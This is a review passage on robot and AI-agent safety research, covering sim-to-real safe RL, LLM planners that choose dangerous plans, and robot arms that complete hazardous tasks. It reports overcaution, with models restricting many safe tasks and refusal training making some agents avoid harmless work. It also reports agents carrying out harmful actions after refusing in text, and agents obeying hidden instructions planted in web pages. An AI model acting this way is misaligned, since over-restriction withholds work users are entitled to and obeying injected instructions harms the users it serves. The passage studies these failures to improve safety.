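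Two simpler remedies also failed for the car. The first was to train with a stricter budget than the one used in the real test. This reduced the real cost, but not by enough, and with a budget of zero the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A stricter budget also imposes the same extra caution everywhere, including on open floor, where the simulators are accurate. The second remedy was to randomize more widely, but in a simulated version of the task, the policies still broke the constraint after the researchers widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

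### Errors that all the simulators share

SPiDR's safety guarantee has two parts. As and colleagues first prove that a policy will stay within budget on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the error term in their bound. This part assumes that the penalty uses the true distance between simulation and reality. A second theorem connects that distance to the disagreement that the method actually measures. With high probability,

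$$D_{\max} \le k_1 v + k_2\,\varepsilon + r_n$$

Here $D_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any simulator's result and the real one for a given state and action, $v$ is the disagreement there, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. The remainder $r_n$ shrinks as developers add simulators, but the term with $\varepsilon$ does not, because $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real physics may lie from the simulators' average. The theorem assumes that this limit exists, which is false if the real robot can reach a state that is impossible in every simulator.

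Suppose every simulator leaves out a delay of a tenth of a second between the brake command and the brakes. At 3 m/s, the real car travels 30 cm further than any of them predicts. Their predictions may still vary with friction, but the missing delay adds nothing to that variation. Because $\lambda$ multiplies the disagreement between simulators, a larger $\lambda$ can compensate only if they disagree at least a little. As and colleagues rule out zero disagreement by assuming that the predictions always have some minimum spread.

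Their example of the bold and cautious actions shows how poorly the substitute can perform. All the simulators in it have identical physics, so their predictions differ only by chance. If the two outcomes are one unit apart, the variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the bold action and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for the cautious one. The bold action therefore gets a slightly smaller penalty, even though it is more dangerous.

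In tests, the method handles shared errors better than this example suggests. As and colleagues tried it on six simulated tasks in which all the training simulators shared an error. A running quadruped trained with a single value for floor friction and was then tested on more slippery floors. The race car's training simulators left out the forces between tyre and ground, which the test simulator included. SPiDR met the constraint in all six tasks, while plain domain randomization failed in all six.

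One likely reason is that the simulators disagree most in unstable situations. For a cart balancing a pole, the disagreement peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where small errors soon have large effects. Randomizing motor strength can thus reveal situations where an error in something else, such as the pole's length, would also be dangerous. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", and the evidence supports that more than it supports a guarantee. On a simulated walking humanoid, the penalty was barely large enough to cover the gap between training and test.

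Other researchers have since tested SPiDR, but only in simulation. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, used three tasks and made the training simulators deliberately optimistic. One task included an unmodelled motor delay, similar to the brake delay above. SPiDR stayed safe in all three.

However, Tangri and Calliess had tuned $\lambda$ separately for each target environment, keeping the values that led to the fewest unsafe deployments. The recommended rule for choosing a starting value gave 7, 0.66 and 120 for the three tasks, but they ended up using 0.1, 0.1 and 5. With 120, no policy could satisfy the constraint. On a real robot, this tuning means trying policies whose safety is still unknown, although starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it reduces the risk.

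Tangri and Calliess also point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify a particular policy on a particular robot. They propose checking each new policy against recordings of an older policy that already runs safely in the real environment. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose a recorded action, the cost that followed counts double. The weighted costs give an estimate of the new policy's cost before it runs on the robot. The new policy replaces the old one only if a cautious upper estimate is below the budget. Errors in the simulator cannot invalidate this check, but it requires an existing safe policy and a new one that behaves fairly similarly.

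Developers can also look for shared errors by running a finished policy in a simulator built on different software. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a small drone's policy this way. In the second, more realistic simulator, a measure of how well the drone followed its commanded speed differed by only 13.2%, but the average depth of its worst intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the largest was 97.1 mm. The same policy had no intrusions on a physical drone, but only 10 of the 100 test cases were flown. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles in training to cover the difference.

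### A wheeled robot in a matching laboratory

SPiDR addresses the danger of averaging over simulators, but averaging over runs is a separate problem. A policy with a cost of 0 in 19 runs and 100 in the twentieth has an average cost of only 5. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by constraining the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs. If those are the worst tenth, the same policy has a value of 50, because its two worst runs have costs of 100 and 0.

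The robot had to drive to a goal in a ten-metre-square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, guided by a laser scanner. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle added 1 to its cost. In simulation, constraining the worst 90% of runs led to collisions in 12.0% of tests, and constraining only the worst 10% reduced this to 1.7%. Average cost can be misleading, since another method had a lower average cost than the 10% constraint (1.17 against 1.52) but more collisions (4.0%).

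The researchers trained the policy on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and then ran it 500 times on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal.

| | Simulation | Clearpath Jackal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

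The real Jackal robot collided in about 40 of 500 runs, compared with the eight or nine expected from the simulated rate. This does not fit the conclusion of He and colleagues, based on the overall safety rate, that the policy kept its safety margins on hardware even though it succeeded less often. The true increase in collisions may be smaller than it looks, because the simulated rate comes from ten routes for each of five training runs and varied by 4.9 points between them.

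The safety rate could stay at 99% because it measures only whether actions the policy might choose next would cause a collision within one control interval. For each state the robot passed through, the researchers calculated the range of actions the policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly off. They then took nine actions from that range and used a simple model of the robot's motion to check whether any would cause a collision within that interval. The safety rate is the percentage of states in which the model showed no collision for any of the nine.

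A robot could crash in every run and still have a high safety rate, because for most of each run it is not about to crash. On the Jackal, 91.0% of the states in runs that ended in collisions counted as safe. The check also assumes that the motion model is correct. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate partly to delays in the physical robot's response, but a delay that is missing from the motion model cannot affect the safety rate. This is the shared-error problem again, in the test instead of the training. The safety rate is still useful for showing that small sensor errors rarely pushed the policy towards an immediate collision.

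The laboratory had the same obstacle layout as the simulation, so although the robot, its sensors and its physics changed, the policy's inputs were probably much like those in training. A network that receives similar inputs will produce similar actions, which helps explain why the overall safety rate barely changed. The range of turning speeds the policy could output under sensor error was also nearly the same, at 0.087 rad/s in simulation and 0.099 rad/s on the Jackal.

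Because the layouts match, the experiment is a fairly clean test of a change in hardware, but the 99% figure doesn't show how the robot would perform in a corridor, a cluttered office or a room with people walking through it. He and colleagues give no collision rate for any other method on the Jackal, so it is unclear how much of the result came from their training method and how much from the familiar room.

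## Language models that plan for robots

The race car and the walking robot were trained with an explicit penalty for harm, but a language model that plans for a robot usually is not. Its developers have trained it to decline harmful requests in text, and a robot maker who uses it as a planner hopes that this caution will carry over to its plans. But many requests that lead to harm give the model no reason to decline. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The person is asking for a safety precaution, and refusing would leave the robot holding the knife near the child.

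The danger lies in the plan. The robot can put the knife on the table, within the child's reach, or it can open a drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer. Both plans do what the person asked. A filter that checks only the instruction would approve the instruction, and the robot could then carry out either plan.

### Danger as a condition on an action

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called DESPITE to find out which kind of plan language models choose. It tests models that write a plan as a list of actions, rather than VLAs, which output movements directly. Each of its 12,279 tasks gives the model a formal description of the objects, starting state, goal and available actions. The description includes facts relevant to safety, such as a child being near the table.

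The model does not see the rules that define danger. These rules are attached to actions and apply only in certain states. A counter $d$ starts at zero and changes with each action $a_i$ in the plan:

$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_a & \text{if } a_i \text{ has a danger condition } c_a \text{ and } c_a \text{ holds at that moment} \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta_a$ is the danger that the action adds. Putting the knife on the table raises $d$ only if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and $d$ is still zero at the end. A program checks this by running the plan, so the same plan always gets the same verdict. Many earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, and its verdicts can vary.

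A language model generated the tasks and danger rules in DESPITE from household planning benchmarks, injury records from US emergency departments and a database of social norms. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. Some of the remaining dangers are mild. In one task the robot salts a dish without checking how salty it already is, and in another it interrupts a church service to make a delivery. A plan counts as "dangerous" if it breaks any of the danger rules, only some of which concern injury.

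### Separating skill from caution

Zhang and colleagues use three main scores. Feasibility, $F$, is the share of tasks for which the model's plan reaches the goal. Safety, $S$, is the share for which it does so without triggering any danger. A poor planner gets a low $S$ even if it is careful, so they added safety intention, $SI$, which ignores whether the plan would work. To calculate $SI$, the program makes each step possible before running it and then checks only for danger. If a plan puts the knife in a drawer without opening the drawer first, it fails on $F$ but counts as safe on $SI$.

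Zhang and colleagues found that, across the 23 models they tested, safety is close to the product of the other two scores:

$$S \approx F \times SI$$

| Model | $F$ | $SI$ | $F \times SI$ | Measured $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 21.6% |

The perfect match for GPT-5 is weak evidence that the formula is accurate, because $S$ and $SI$ measure almost the same thing when almost every plan works. For Llama, the formula overestimates safety by nearly 6 points. Only 41% of Llama's working plans were safe, so about 64% of its failed plans must have counted as safe to bring $SI$ up to 52%.

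Failed plans could look safer for two reasons. First, a broken plan may leave out the dangerous action, and a plan that does nothing scores as safe, as with the robot arms that kept to the safety rules because they never touched anything. Second, careful plans may fail more often because they are longer. A typical DESPITE task takes about five actions, and the safe plan usually needs one more than the dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the $SI$ verdict every time, which favours the second explanation, although 50 is a small sample.

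### Larger models plan better but are not much more careful

The main results come from 1,044 tasks that were difficult for a reference group of seven models, so the failure rates would be lower on a typical sample.

The 18 open models had between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Their feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while their safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. On average, a tenfold increase in size added 26.8 points to feasibility and 4.5 to safety intention. Larger open models completed more tasks safely, mainly because more of their plans worked.

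For the same reason, the larger models more often produced dangerous plans that a robot could carry out. The smallest Llama model did this in 0.5% of tasks and the largest in 30.9%. A robot maker who replaces a weak planner with a stronger one of the same kind should expect more accidents as well as more successes.

GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting (81.4%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (71.6%) did much better on safety intention. All three are proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Open reasoning models stayed below 57%, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, two proprietary models tested without extended reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high scores may require both extended reasoning and some feature of proprietary training. This is a guess, because only three models scored this high and there is little public information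 about how their developers trained them.

They may understate the effect of reasoning, though. Turning reasoning on in one DeepSeek model raised safety intention from 46.4% to 56.9%, more than the average gain from a hundredfold increase in size. Among that model's working plans, the safe share rose from 37% to 57%. Two Qwen models became worse planners with reasoning on, so the effect depends on the model.

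Gemini 3 Pro, the best planner, produced a working plan for 99.6% of tasks but a safe one for only 71.3%, so skill at planning does not guarantee safety. The paper gives the share of tasks with dangerous plans as 28.3% in the abstract and 28.7% in the results. The abstract is right, since 99.6 − 71.3 = 28.3. The 28.7% figure is 100 − 71.3, which also counts the 0.4% of tasks for which the model produced no working plan.

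In a smaller experiment that comes close to testing transfer, Zhang and colleagues took 50 tasks and added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the list of things the robot could do, without changing the goals or dangers. GPT-5-mini still reached the goal almost every time, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points. A real kitchen offers a robot far more irrelevant options than a benchmark does, so the main results may be optimistic in this respect.

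### Recognising a danger and planning around it

DESPITE alone cannot show that safety failed to transfer. A model that puts the knife on the table might also have failed to identify the danger when asked about a description of the scene, in which case it had no relevant caution to transfer. To distinguish this from a failure of transfer, researchers have to test both the judgement and the plans of the same model.

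*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared how often eleven models recognised kitchen hazards with how often they acted to remove them. The six kinds of hazard included a phone lying in a sink that the robot was about to use. One copy of each model looked at the scene and named any hazards. Another copy chose the robot's next action and passed only if that action removed the hazard. When both copies also had a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5% of the hazards but acted on only 60.1%. The largest open model named 60.8% and acted on 12.3%.

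Another open model, Qwen 3 VL 32B, chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard and 19.7% of the time when there was one, so general weakness at planning does not explain the gap. Most of the wrong choices were to carry on with the task.

The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added none, so some apparent recognition may only reflect a tendency to report hazards whether or not they are present. The scoring was also stricter for actions than for words, because a model could describe a hazard in many ways but only one action counted as removing it. The gap also depended heavily on the type of hazard. Gemini 2.5 Pro named and dealt with every fire hazard, but it named 76.5% of trip hazards and dealt with 11.8%. It ran on only 100 examples, so each category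 is small.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between judging single actions and writing whole plans. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified 99.2% of unsafe actions, but only 37.5% of the plans it wrote without safety advice were free of hazards.

Much of this difference arises because the scenes contained about 12 potential hazards each, and failing to avoid one was enough to make a plan unsafe. If these failures are independent, a planner that avoids 92% of hazards will produce a safe plan only about 37% of the time, because $0.92^{12} \approx 0.37$. At the 99.2% rate from the single-action test, about 91% of plans would be safe. The gap of more than 60 points between the two tests thus corresponds to a gap of about 7 points per hazard. The smaller gap is still a real loss, and the person living with the robot is affected by the safety of whole plans.

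Some of the hazards in *CAPSafe* are also matters of tidiness, such as leaving a cabinet open, and a model may not treat them as dangerous unless told to. Gemini could plan much more safely than it did without guidance. Adding written safety guidelines raised its share of hazard-free plans from 37.5% to 70.4%. With guidelines, examples of careful plans and a chance to revise its own plan, it reached 84.8%.

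### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, so the DESPITE scores do not cover the models that robot makers would choose today. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test that included two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received an instruction and an image of a robot at work. It had to choose a type of response (such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question or going ahead with precautions), name the risk and propose the next action.

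On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a prohibited task, and GPT-6 Astra went ahead in 0.4% of cases. Recognising requests that a robot should refuse is nearly solved in this format. But the two models got the whole decision right only 56% of the time. They were often too cautious, restricting 49% and 42%, respectively, of the tasks that were safe to carry out as requested.

A second set of tests used image sequences showing a task in progress. In some of these tests, the right response was to go ahead with precautions. Cui and colleagues examined the answers in which a model chose that response and correctly named the risk. The proposed action or precautions were still inadequate in 27.1% of these answers from GPT-6 Astra and 20.2% from Claude. This is the clearest evidence that current models can recognise a danger and still handle it badly, because both happen in the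 same answer.

The test has weaknesses. Its images came from an AI video generator, and another language model, GPT-5, graded the answers, although it agreed with human experts about 93% of the time. The models only described what the robot should do. In the tests by Alt and by Sun and colleagues, models that objected to a danger in conversation often went ahead when they controlled the robot step by step, so models that refused almost every time in this test may not do so when they control a robot.

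### Planning one step at a time

In DESPITE, the model writes the whole plan in advance from a complete description, but a household robot more often discovers its surroundings as it works. *IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tested models under these conditions in 161 simulated household scenarios. The model received camera images, chose one action, saw the result and chose again. It might open a cabinet, for example, and find that the plate it needs is dirty.

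The robot had to take each precaution at the right time. If it put an apple on the dirty plate and then wiped the plate, it failed the test because the plate had to be clean first, even though the apple ended up on a clean plate. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. It met 81.5% of the safety conditions that follow an action, such as turning off the stove after cooking, but only 16.7% of those that come before an action, such as moving a bottle of oil away from a burner.

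When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly which conditions to meet, it met 91.2% of them and completed 67.5% of tasks safely. They conclude that the main weakness is noticing hazards. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues found that models failed to act on hazards they could name. The two findings are compatible, because the models in the second study usually noticed more hazards when they had a written description of the scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5% of the hazards with a description, but only 52.5% with images alone. A robot that relies on its cameras may therefore miss some hazards and fail to act on others that it notices.

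Models newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. In *SafeRelBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar step-by-step test on seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test focused on spatial hazards, which depend on how objects are arranged, such as a fragile object resting on something the robot has to move. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks, but only 40% safely. On comparison tasks without spatial hazards, it completed 93%, and 65% safely. Spatial hazards therefore lowered both rates, but they lowered the rate of safe completion more.

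### Whether refusal is the right skill

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers were wrong to expect refusal to make actions safe. They write about software agents that send messages, move money and delete records, but the argument would apply to robots too. It runs as follows:

1. When a text is harmful, the harm is in the text itself. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asked for them. A model can learn to recognise such text, and withholding it prevents the harm.
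2. When an action is harmful, the harm lies in a mismatch between the authority that the action uses and the authority that the user granted. Deleting an account is harmless if the user wanted it gone and harmful if the user only asked to see how deletion works.
3. The model does not see how much authority the user granted. It may also be unable to tell whether an instruction came from the user or from a stranger who hid it in a web page.
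4. Training on examples cannot teach a distinction that is missing from the examples. The model learns superficial cues instead, such as alarming words.

Li and Zhao conclude that safety has to come from outside the model. They recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege) and having a separate program check each action against those permissions. They also object that refusal can only block an action entirely, while the safe course is often to do the task in a more limited way.

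They report that a model that developers had trained to resist hidden instructions carried out harmful requests, such as deleting a user's account, in 78% of attacks that avoided the usual warning words. The same model without that training refused to delete the account.

Other tests of software agents confirm that a model can refuse a request in text and still act unsafely. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models harmful requests first in chat and then with software tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to unsafe tool use. The second version of each request named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes wrote that they would not do something and did it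 in the same response.

These results show that a model can have one of these skills without the other, but not that a model cannot learn to act safely. The best reply to Li and Zhao is that the third step of their argument fails in the knife example, because DESPITE gives the model the information it needs, namely that a child is near the table. Their remedy, a program that checks permissions, would not help either. The user asked the robot to put the knife down, so the program would approve putting it on the table or in the drawer.

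Differences between equally skilled planners also suggest that training affects safety. GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model both produced working plans for more than 99% of the DESPITE tasks, but 81% of GPT-5's plans were safe, compared with 56% of DeepSeek's. Cui and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by fine-tuning a small open model on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. The share of single-image decisions it got completely right rose from 37.3% to 52.2%.

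That training had a drawback of the kind Li and Zhao predict. In the image sequences, the share of harmless tasks that the model restricted rose from 47.4% to 71.9%. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in software agents. Fine-tuning on written refusals made some models use tools more safely without affecting harmless requests, but other models stopped using their tools even when a request was harmless. Models seem able to learn to act safely, but current methods often make them more reluctant in general.

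Li and Zhao could answer that the user never gave the robot permission to leave a knife within a child's reach. This is reasonable, but it means that the user's permission includes unspoken rules about knives and children, which something has to work out from the scene. Li and Zhao list specifying authority as an unsolved problem. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes one possible compromise, a separate model that uses the scene to assess whether each action the planner proposes is risky. This moves the check outside the planner, as Li and Zhao recommend. But the checker is also a trained model, so it can protect the child only if training can teach it that the table is the wrong place for the knife.

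## Robot arms that apply a safe skill to a dangerous object

A program can check a written plan before a robot moves, as in DESPITE. A VLA produces no written plan, so any understanding it has of danger can only show in what the arm does. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested for such understanding by giving robot arms pairs of tasks that need the same movements, one harmless and one dangerous. Arms trained only on the harmless tasks completed the dangerous ones nearly as often as the harmless ones.

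### One movement, two scenes

In one pair, the arm pushes an object into a slot that is harmless in one scene and a power socket in the other. In another, the arm hands a baby a toy or a knife. In a third, it places a power bank on a tray or a stove top. Within each pair, the layout, starting position and required movements are the same, and only the roles of the objects and the wording of the instruction differ.

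Chen and colleagues based their hazards partly on ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots. The hazards fall into seven categories: electricity, fire, chemicals, personal injury, food, privacy and property. The main simulated test has ten dangerous tasks, each with harmless counterparts.

Pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one helps to separate judgement from skill. If a robot fails to push a fork into a socket, an observer can't tell from that alone whether it held back or fumbled, but its success rate on the harmless slot gives a baseline. An arm that succeeds with the harmless slot in 47% of runs and with the socket in 44% is mostly limited by skill. If its rate on the socket were 2% instead, it would probably be responding to the danger.

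Tests without this comparison are harder to interpret. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) reports that ten families of robot models produced movement on 100% of its hazardous inputs. However, its strictest criterion counted any movement as unsafe, even a wave of the arm that would have caused no harm.

HazardArena's pairs aren't perfectly matched. Two objects that require the same movement can still differ in shape, weight and how easily they slip, and a policy may be less familiar with one of them. Small differences in results within a pair therefore prove little.

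### How far the arm got

Robot arms fail so often that completion is a poor measure of what they were trying to do. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded three stages of each simulated run:

- An attempt begins when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the object that matters at that point in the task.
- A commit occurs when the gripper, or the object it is moving, reaches a critical region where the task is nearly complete. For the socket, this region is a thin shell around the opening. For the knife, it is the space around the baby where a hand-over would take place.
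- Success means that the simulator's condition for completing the task is true. In a dangerous scene, success is the harm itself.

For the object being moved, the time of the commit is

$$t_{commit} = \min\{t \ge t_{attempt} : d(G_t(o), R) \le \epsilon_R\}$$

where $G_t(o)$ is the space that object $o$ occupies at time $t$, $R$ is the critical region, $d$ is the shortest distance between them and $\epsilon_R$ is a tolerance set for each task. A commit counts only after an attempt, so an arm that sweeps past the socket on its way elsewhere does not register one.

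The socket task shows why completion rates alone can mislead. Two of the four VLAs tested, NORA and VLA-Adapter, completed the dangerous version in 0.34 and 0.36 of runs, a difference of about three runs out of roughly 150 per model. But NORA committed in 0.62 of runs and VLA-Adapter in 0.46, a difference of about 24 runs. NORA looks marginally safer by completion rate, even though it reached the socket far more often. With a steadier grip, it would probably have completed many more of those runs.

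The commit rate is also biased. The gripper alone can trigger it, so an arm that has dropped the fork and continues the motion empty-handed still counts as committed. The rate is therefore better evidence of what a policy was doing than of how much danger it created.

Averaging over the ten tasks gives these rates for the fully trained models:

| VLA | Commits, harmless → dangerous | Completions, harmless → dangerous | Share of commits completed, harmless → dangerous |
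|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14% → 13% | 7% → 6% | 51% → 48% |
| VLA-Adapter | 53% → 44% | 25% → 22% | 48% → 50% |
| NORA | 68% → 50% | 28% → 23% | 41% → 46% |
| π0 | 66% → 61% | 36% → 33% | 55% → 54% |

Once an arm had committed to a task, it finished dangerous tasks about as often as harmless ones. If the arms had been stopping at the last moment to avoid harm, the share in the last column would have been lower in the dangerous scenes. About half of the committed runs failed in each kind of scene, which suggests that the arms failed because they were clumsy.

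Any caution would therefore have to show up before the commit. NORA is the best candidate, since it committed less often in the dangerous version of all ten tasks, but the pattern across tasks doesn't look much like caution. On the microwave task, where the dangerous object was an egg, NORA's commit rate fell from 48% to 8% and π0's fell from 35% to 11%. On the task of handing something to a baby, π0 committed in 92% of the harmless runs and 94% of the runs with a dangerous object. If a policy were responding to danger, its commit rate should drop more on the baby task than on the egg task. The rates may have dropped on the egg task just because the egg was harder to handle.

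### Practice on harmless tasks

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all four VLAs only on demonstrations of harmless tasks. The first version of the experiment had six pairs and used 600 demonstrations, 100 for each task. They saved each model early in training and again at the end, then tested both saved copies on both halves of every pair.

Dangerous completions rose in all 24 combinations of model and task. On the socket pair, π0's completion rate rose from 8% to 47% on the harmless slot and from 2% to 44% on the socket. OpenVLA-OFT, the weakest of the four models, rose from 0% to 12% on the slot and from 0% to 11% on the socket. A developer who tested only the harmless tasks would have seen steady improvement without learning that the arm was also getting better at pushing forks into sockets.

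This is the simplest of the four ways in which expected safety can be missing, because the demonstrations used in robot training never included a situation in which the right response was to stop. Any reason to expect caution came from the vision-language models that the VLAs were built from. Whether a model still represents harm internally after robot training is a separate question.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, report a more basic problem, which is that a robot can act even when it has been given no instruction. They gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. With every policy, the robot started moving in all 200 episodes. With five of the six, it went on to complete a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. They also gave two of the policies instructions for impossible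 actions, and the robot completed an unrequested task in 61–73% of those episodes.

Jang and colleagues trace this to how developers train VLAs. Every training example pairs an input with a movement, and some developers delete the moments when the demonstrator's robot stood still. A policy trained this way gets no examples in which the right output is to do nothing.

HazardArena's dangerous completions may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model judges danger than they seem. An arm that moves without an instruction has not considered a request and accepted it. The danger to a person nearby is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. A policy that recognises danger but cannot stay still needs training examples of staying still, while one that cannot recognise danger needs examples showing which scenes are dangerous.

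### The same test on a physical arm

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with π0 on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research labs. They used five groups of tasks, which involved a baby, utensils near a power strip, fire, mixing substances and throwing away valuables. Each group had two harmless instructions and one dangerous one. They ran each instruction 100 times, shifting the objects by up to 5 cm and turning them by up to 15 degrees between trials.

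After training only on harmless tasks, π0 succeeded in 46.0% of 1,000 harmless trials and 39.6% of 500 dangerous ones. With this many trials, the gap is probably not due to chance, but differences between the objects could explain it. Even if safe behaviour explained the whole gap, it would have prevented only about one in seven of the dangerous completions expected at the harmless success rate.

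In the Franka tests, a soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip had no mains power and the cigarette was unlit. These substitutes can change the result when a model reasons about what it sees. In physical tests by Sun and colleagues, language models refused before moving in 69 trials with a baby doll, in 35 of those because the doll might be a real infant. A policy that recognised the mannequin would have had less reason to hold back on the Franka. This matters less for π0, which behaved much the same in simulation, where the scene contained a baby instead of a mannequin.

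Chen and colleagues do not state whether the demonstrations for the Franka came from the physical arm or from the simulator, so it is unclear whether the experiment tests sim-to-real transfer. If they came from the simulator, the skill transferred both from simulation to hardware and from harmless to dangerous objects. If they came from the physical arm, the policy moved only from harmless to dangerous objects, and the experiment repeats the simulated finding on hardware.

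π0 seems more likely to have been trained on physical demonstrations. Its 46% success rate is higher than its 36% average in simulation, which would be surprising if it had seen only simulated images, although the two sets of tasks differ. Either way, π0 applied skills learned on harmless objects to dangerous ones without any visible caution.

### Refusal examples and an outside judge

Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The first was to add refusal examples to the training data. In each one, the arm is given a dangerous instruction, begins the task and approaches the work area, then returns to its resting position before carrying out the instruction. The training set contained equal numbers of refusal examples and harmless demonstrations.

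On the Franka, this cut dangerous completions from 39.6% to 0.4%, or 2 of 500 trials. The arm completed none of the 100 dangerous trials with the baby mannequin, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. In simulation, the trained policies still made errors on easily confused pairs.

The 0.4% figure is impressive, but it does not show that the arm learned to recognise danger, because Chen and colleagues report no test on hazards missing from the refusal examples. A policy that had learned to back away whenever the instruction mentioned a fork and a power strip would get the same score as one that recognised the electrical hazard. As in CoinRun, two rules lead to the same behaviour in training. Only a test on a new kind of hazard would show which one the arm learned.

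The second remedy leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate layer that can stop it. In one version, the layer follows hand-written rules about objects, such as keeping liquids away from electrical devices. These rules blocked the dangerous tasks without affecting the harmless ones. But the researchers wrote the rules for hazards they had designed themselves, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what such a layer could achieve.

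In the other version, an outside VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives an image, the instruction and a short description of the intended movement, and judges whether the next step could cause harm. If it flags the step, the layer holds the arm still.

| What the judge received | Dangerous scenes it stopped | Harmless scenes it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 83% | 14% |
| Text only | 92% | 25% |
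| Image only | 24% | 13% |

The judge relied mostly on the text, which works in HazardArena because the dangerous instructions name the dangerous objects. A person at home might point and tell the robot to put something "over there". The judge would then have to rely on the image, which was its weak point.

Its results also varied by hazard. It caught electrical and privacy hazards well, was overcautious about fire, and missed every property hazard, letting the arm throw a gold ring and an ID card into the bin. One reason may be that its instructions are to judge whether the next step "could cause harm", with no mention of loss or damage. Another is that a picture of a ring and a bin doesn't show whether the owner wants to keep the ring. Li and Zhao's argument about authority fits this case much better than it fits the case of the knife and the child.

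Refusal examples work best for hazards the developers thought to include, and they can fail when a dangerous scene closely resembles a harmless one. The judge needs no examples of the robot's tasks, but it can miss an entire category of hazard.

### Stopping after the arm has started

Both remedies are meant to act before the arm starts a task. A robot may also have to stop halfway through, for instance when a child walks in. When Sun and colleagues ran language models on a physical robot, only 12 of the models' 214 refusals came after the task had begun.

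In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT in simulation to refuse one task at a time, using several methods, including refusal examples modelled on HazardArena's. They then let the original policy begin the forbidden task and handed control to the trained policy partway through.

From a normal start, the policies trained on refusal examples almost never completed the forbidden task. After a handover, the policy trained to leave a stove off turned it on in 97.5% of runs if it took over early and in all runs if it took over midway. Another policy, trained not to put a wine bottle on a rack, never did so when it took over midway, but it caused a physical incident in 65% of runs, mainly by dropping the bottle. Measuring only task completion would have missed these incidents.

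On two other sets of tasks, by contrast, policies trained on refusal examples completed the forbidden task in 0% and 1.4% of runs after a handover. The stove policy probably failed because its refusal examples all ended before the gripper touched the stove, and usually before the point of the midway handover. They showed the gripper turning back on the way, so the policy had no example of what to do once it was at the stove.

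A second experiment supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained policies to hold still during forbidden tasks, using examples only from the period before the gripper closed. After a handover, these policies completed nearly every forbidden task. When the researchers spread the same number of examples over the whole task, the completion rate fell to 0.6%, so the difference came from which moments the examples covered.

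The full method trains the policy on examples from every moment of the forbidden task, in which the arm stays where it is and the gripper keeps its grip. The policy also continues to train on demonstrations of permitted tasks. This reduced completions of the forbidden task after a handover from 99.7% to 1.3% on average, with no dropped objects, while success on permitted tasks stayed between 93% and 97%. Training on the refusal examples reduced success on permitted tasks more in one set of tasks, from 94% to 77%.

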